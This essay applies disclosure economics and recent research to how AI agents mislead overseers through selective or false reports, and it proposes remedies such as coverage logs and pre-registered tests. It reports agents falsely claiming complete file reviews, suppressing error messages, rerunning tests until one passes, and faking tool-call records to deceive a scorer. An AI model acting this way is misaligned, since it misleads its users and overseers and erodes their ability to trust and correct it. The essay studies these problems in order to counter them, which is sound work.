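*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product and wants to sell as much of it as possible. He can conceal any fact but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can verify what he tells her. Milgrom builds on an argument by Sanford Grossman to prove that if the buyer can also tell when the salesman is withholding something, he discloses everything that matters to her decision.

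Suppose an overseer asked an agent to read 100 files, and the agent can prove how many it read. It is equally likely to have read 100, 75, 50, 25 or none. If the overseer assumed a silent agent had read 50, the average, an agent that had read 100 or 75 would gain by revealing its count. Silent agents would then be those that had read 50, 25 or none, an average of 25, so an agent that had read 50 would reveal its count too. An agent that had read 25 would do the same for the same reason. Only an agent that had read nothing would stay silent, so the overseer could infer this from its silence.

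This argument fails if the overseer can't tell whether the agent has anything to withhold. Suppose half of all plans are sound, and the agent has a decisive test result for 60% of plans and no result for the others. If it reports passes and conceals failures, it reports nothing for 40% of the sound plans and all the unsound ones. A plan with no report is then sound 29% of the time, down from 50%, but the overseer can't tell whether the agent concealed a failed test or never ran one.

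Limited attention also weakens the argument. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones up to that limit. A buyer who understands this assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. She isn't fooled on average, but she learns less than she would from all the facts.

Real people are often less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback on how they were doing.

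A few true disclosures can also have a large effect. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a game in which two players take turns, each making n choices between two moves. One player is cautious and judges every move by its worst possible outcome. The other, the manipulator, can truthfully reveal some of its own future moves. They prove that the manipulator needs at most n disclosures to bring about any outcome that disclosure can produce. If each player makes ten choices, the game can unfold in over a million ways, but the manipulator needs at most ten disclosures.

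### A check designed to win approval

An agent that must report every result can still influence its overseer by choosing what to test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a case and must then report the full outcome to a judge. The example's numbers also apply to an agent that draws up heating plans for an installer, who earns money on each plan a surveyor approves.

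Suppose 30% of the plans are sound, and the surveyor approves a plan if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. Without any check, the surveyor rejects every plan. With a perfect check, the surveyor approves the 30% that are sound. But the agent can do better for the installer with a check that always passes sound plans and also passes 3/7 of the unsound ones:

share of plans that pass = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

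Half of the plans that pass the check are sound, which is just enough for the surveyor to approve them. The surveyor therefore approves 60% of all plans while knowing that only 30% are sound. The surveyor makes no mistake in reasoning and knows exactly how the check works and who designed it.

| Check | Plans approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 100% |
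| Designed to win approval | 60% | 70% |

The last column is an added calculation. A 50% threshold implies that wrongly approving a plan is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. On that assumption, the agent's check is worth nothing to the surveyor. Good's theorem implies that the free evidence does the surveyor no harm on average, but the installer gets all the benefit.

A stricter surveyor who required 90% confidence would get a better check, because the agent could let through only 1 in 21 unsound plans. The surveyor would approve 33% of plans and make the correct decision on 97%. That standard is hard to stick to because a surveyor with these payoffs does better by approving a plan that is 60% likely to be sound. It works only if the agent believes that the surveyor would reject such a plan anyway.

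Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or hide a result after seeing it, but an agent that runs its own tests often can.

### The best of ten attempts

Suppose a sound plan passes a test 90% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. A pass on one planned test multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the agent instead runs the test up to ten times and reports only the first pass, a sound plan will almost certainly produce one, but so will 89% of unsound plans. The reported pass then multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

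The table shows how likely a plan is to be sound after the agent reports one pass, if 30% of plans are sound and the attempts are independent.

| Attempts allowed | Unsound plans that get a pass | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 66% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 | 54% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 | 47% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 32% |

A surveyor who assumes that the agent ran one test will be 66% confident that the plan is sound and will approve it, but knowing that the agent allowed itself ten attempts would lower that confidence to 32% and lead the surveyor to reject the plan. If the agent reported one pass and nine failures, the surveyor could be almost certain that the plan was unsound, because a sound plan would hardly ever fail nine of ten tests.

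### Training on what a person can see

An agent can learn to report selectively without planning to, if its training rewards reports that look good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of which of two attempts is better. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what this training teaches when people see only part of what the agent did.

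In their model, G is the true value of an attempt, and G_obs is the value a person would expect it to have after seeing the visible part. The person can be wrong in either direction:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Standard training raises G_obs, whether or not it raises G. Lang and colleagues define two ways this goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than a comparison agent and causes more overestimation. In overjustification, the agent causes less underestimation than the comparison agent but does worse work, for instance because it spends effort proving what it did. They prove that if the agent that looks best isn't truly the best, it must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly best agent that looks worse. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees.

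One of their examples is an agent that installs two pieces of software and can suppress error messages. A person who sees no message about the second piece can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose this person rates a failed installation at −5 and a skipped one at 0, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure. They would then rate the empty log at −1 and a visible error message at −5, so training will favour the agent that suppresses the message. If the person were more suspicious, they would rate the empty log lower, and the agent would gain less by hiding errors.

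Too much suspicion causes the opposite fault. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves the log empty. If the person assumes that an empty log means the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to print a long log that the person doesn't want to read.

Lang and colleagues also gave the training process exact information about what the simulated person could see and believe. In four test cases, ordinary training never produced the best available agent, while training with this information did so in three. It failed in the other case because a successful installation looked the same to the person whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the feedback couldn't show how much the person minded the suppression. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, since similar ambiguity remained in that case. In practice, developers would have to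 estimate what each person believes, though small errors in that estimate do little harm when the feedback is unambiguous.

### When a helpful assistant withholds

An assistant can withhold information even when its goals match the user's. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the user but lacks some of the user's information. The paper defines observation interference as choosing an action that leaves the user less informed than another action with otherwise identical effects.

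Such an assistant often has good reason to inform the user. In one example, an installation succeeds half the time, and the user can then run an experiment that is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user shouldn't run it. If the assistant turns on logging, the user can see whether the installation succeeded and run the experiment only if it did, which is worth 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

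An assistant that has private information may need to hide some evidence from the user. Suppose the user asks for a list of available software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on the machine. If it can't send a message, it should remove the versions that won't work, so that the user picks one that will. Each removal hides an item, but a user who knows the rule learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint plan in which the assistant's policy as a whole hides nothing. They also prove that free and reliable communication would remove the need to hide individual items, though they expect that in practice messages will take time and people will sometimes misunderstand them.

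An assistant might also withhold or alter information to find out what the user wants. In another example, it shows the user a false choice between two types of computer because the answer will reveal a preference that the real choice wouldn't. This is harder to defend, since the user sees an option that doesn't exist. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the user can state the preference.

The third reason is human error. Suppose one of two settings is better by either 1 or 7 units, with equal probability, and the user doesn't know which one is better or by how much. The assistant can show a full manual with the exact values or a short summary that names only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose more reliably when the difference between options is larger, with the chance of picking an option proportional to e raised to its expected value. With the summary,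 the better setting has an expected value of 4, so the user picks it 98% of the time and gains 3.93 units on average. With the manual, the user picks it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and nearly always when it is 7, and gains 3.86 units on average. The summary is therefore slightly better, even though it omits true and relevant information.

Third parties can give an assistant another reason to stay silent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a defender whose AI can publicly prove the defender's strength. The paper shows that such an AI can leave the defender worse off than having no AI, even though it always chooses the message that helps most at the time. The AI will prove that a strong defender is strong, because that deters an attack. By the disclosure argument, an attacker who sees no proof can then infer that the defender is weak. The defender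 would do better if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing.

An overseer therefore can't treat every omission as evidence of bad intent. But the homeowner in these examples would lose nothing by knowing the agent's rule for what to leave out. An agent that drops unaccredited installers from a list can say so.

### Claims that a test can refute

An overseer can also ask the agent about its own abilities. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, works out when testing can catch a false answer. Suppose an agent claims that it can distinguish an official grant page from a fake one. If the two look identical to it, it must respond to both in the same way, so an overseer who can tell them apart and shows it both will catch it making a mistake. (The model assumes that the same input always produces the same reply, so in practice the overseer would need several pairs to rule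 out lucky guesses.)

An agent that falsely claims it can't distinguish two pages is much safer from detection than one that falsely claims it can. It can respond to both pages identically, as an agent that really couldn't distinguish them would. Testing its answers can therefore expose an agent that overstates what it can distinguish, but not one that understates it. Even an honest agent may fail to report a difference, because if two pages look the same when it sees them separately, it has no way to know that they differ.

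Agents may have less incentive to understate their confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models agents that report high or low confidence to a user who is deciding whether to delegate a task. Understating confidence on an easy task benefits an agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks, and the paper proves that a low report can be as good a sign only if at most half of the agents are honest. This result applies to agents that want the user to delegate to them. An agent that would rather avoid a task could still gain from understating its ability.

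### Reports on files that nobody read

The clearest measurements of false reporting come from OverclaimBench, a test published in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. The five tasks were to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a set of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review a cloud configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release.

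Nothing obstructed the agents. Each collection fit in every model's context window, the tools worked, and the prompts contained no pressure or instructions to hide anything. The agents were also asked to explain how they had scoped their review. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Lines read by helper agents counted too. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap. Together these are the 80.4% of incomplete reviews that Smyth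 and colleagues call misleading.

| Model | Reviews that touched every file | Incomplete: admitted the gap | Incomplete: didn't mention it | Incomplete: claimed to be complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
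| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

These reports are misleading because the reader can't tell which files the agent skipped. Skipping files is sometimes sensible, and stopping too early is a separate fault. Grok rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't mention the files it hadn't read, so its readers were little better off than if it had lied about them.

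Agents that left gaps in their review missed more defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four in each collection. Agents that had touched every file missed 32.4% of them, compared with 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review and 42.0% for those that didn't mention the gap. Agents that admitted the gap missed 76.8%, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, whose defects were generally harder to find. So the false claim itself doesn't cause the missed defects. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and hardly any when they hadn't. An admission at least warns the user that more defects may remain.

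Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six of the models. In some, they required the agent to delegate large parts of the work to helper agents, and in the others they forbade it. Delegation increased the share of reviews that touched every file. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, delegation raised that share.

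The overall rates probably don't apply to easier work, because Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with evidence scattered across files after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies. However, an agent can touch a file and see only one line of it, and among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the text.

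### Missing obstacles and flattering averages

Agents can also leave out problems they ran into. Smyth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Guo and colleagues gave agents broken tools, missing files or decoy sources. Some agents concealed the problem and reported success. Similarly, a homeowner's agent might fail to open the official grant page, take the amount from an installer's site and not mention the failure.

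An AI research agent's summary can mislead even when it is true and the agent hasn't hidden anything. Srinivasan and Paragiri describe two versions of a wildfire model from their research agent. The versions scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference too small to mean anything. But the higher-scoring version had lowered accuracy in the northern forests by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other. The overall score averaged this loss with improvements elsewhere, so an agent that truthfully reported its best score would have recommended the worse model.

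An outside program that checked the results region by region rejected the top scorer. This shows that an overseer who asks for a single number can receive a selective report from an agent that has followed instructions. The evidence is one clean run, and it doesn't show an agent choosing to hide a bad result, because the agent never saw the regional groupings that exposed the damage.

### Carelessness, reward and intent

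An agent's report can be incomplete because the agent was careless, because training rewarded reports that look complete, or because the agent is deliberately steering its overseer. OverclaimBench can't distinguish these causes because it only compares the agent's report with its actions.

Carelessness could explain some of the false claims. An agent that has opened dozens of files may lose track of which ones it skipped, and one that relies on helpers may repeat their claims without checking them. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If agents were only losing track, they should have made fewer false claims when they had read almost nothing. A careless agent should also sometimes claim to have read less than it did, but the benchmark didn't measure this.

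The case for reward as a cause is stronger, though mostly indirect. Lang and colleagues show in theory and in small simulations that training on partial observations can favour concealment. Smyth and colleagues add that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI traced to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI reported reducing such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Either the effect of this training didn't carry over to long reviews or something else also contributes.

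The training tasks may also have been too easy. If finishing the work always took little effort, an agent that learned to do the work and one that learned to claim it was done would have behaved identically and received the same rewards. They would behave differently only on longer tasks. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

To show that an agent deliberately steered its overseer, we need evidence that it acted on what it expected the overseer to see. The most direct example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents, supposed to be running in isolation, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. Smyth and colleagues report that, according to the evaluator METR, the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 records showed clear signs of faked tool calls.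 The incident shows that agents can falsify evidence for an expected reader, but because these agents were already trying to cheat, it gives little evidence about why an agent on an ordinary file review claims to have read everything.

### Evidence the agent doesn't choose

The simplest remedy is to have a program compute coverage from the tool log and attach it to the report, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on the agent's memory or honesty about which files it opened. For a web search, the program could list every query, result and page the agent opened, including those it left out of its answer. The homeowner could then see that the agent had opened four pages of complaints and cited none of them.

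Mahran's analysis indicates that if an agent controls one source of evidence, such as its final report, and the overseer compares it with sources the agent can't influence, the agent can hide only what all those other sources also miss. A log of opened files exposes a false claim to have read a file, but not a false account of what the file contains. The faked tool calls show why the log has to come from a system the agent can't influence. Rewarding an agent for how many files it opens would create another problem, because it could open every file and read only one line of each.

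Fixing tests in advance deals with unreported attempts. If the overseer specifies the test, the number of attempts and what counts as a pass before the agent starts, one pass again multiplies the odds by 4.5. In the surveyor's case, a test that passes 90% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones gives the correct decision on 83% of plans, compared with 70% for the check the agent designed to win approval. The surveyor therefore gains from choosing the test, even though it wrongly fails some sound plans, which the agent's check never does. For research agents, the overseer should also decide in advance which breakdowns to report, such as results for each region. Nobody can list every useful test before an investigation begins, but an agent can still run extra tests if it reports all of them and labels them as unplanned.

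An overseer can also gather some of the evidence independently. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) includes "decoupled evidence" among the design principles for overseeing agents and warns that people may accept a fluent explanation in place of evidence. Dykstra also notes that current systems sound about equally sure whether or not they have good grounds.

An overseer can get independent evidence without repeating the whole search. Suppose an agent's search returned 100 pages, 20 of which contradict its conclusion, and the report cites none of those 20. An overseer who opens five of the 100 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one contradiction, and opening ten raises that to 90%. Random selection matters because the agent could easily supply ten pages that all agree. But if just one of the 100 pages contains the decisive fact, a random sample of ten will include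 it only 10% of the time. Sampling the agent's results also can't correct a badly chosen query, so the overseer should run at least one search of their own, though pages planted by outsiders could still turn up in it.

Lang and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for training, in which people examine a few attempts in full and judge the rest on what is easily visible. The fewer attempts they examine in full, the larger the penalty for a false report has to be. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report that appears complete and 0.7 to one that admits a gap. If the grader audits 10% of reports, a false claim of completeness has to score below −2 when caught to average less than an admitted gap. If the grader audits half of them, any score below 0.4 is enough. Computing coverage from logs would make it practical to audit every report for unread files, so people could reserve their slower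 checks for what the agent wrote about the files it did read.
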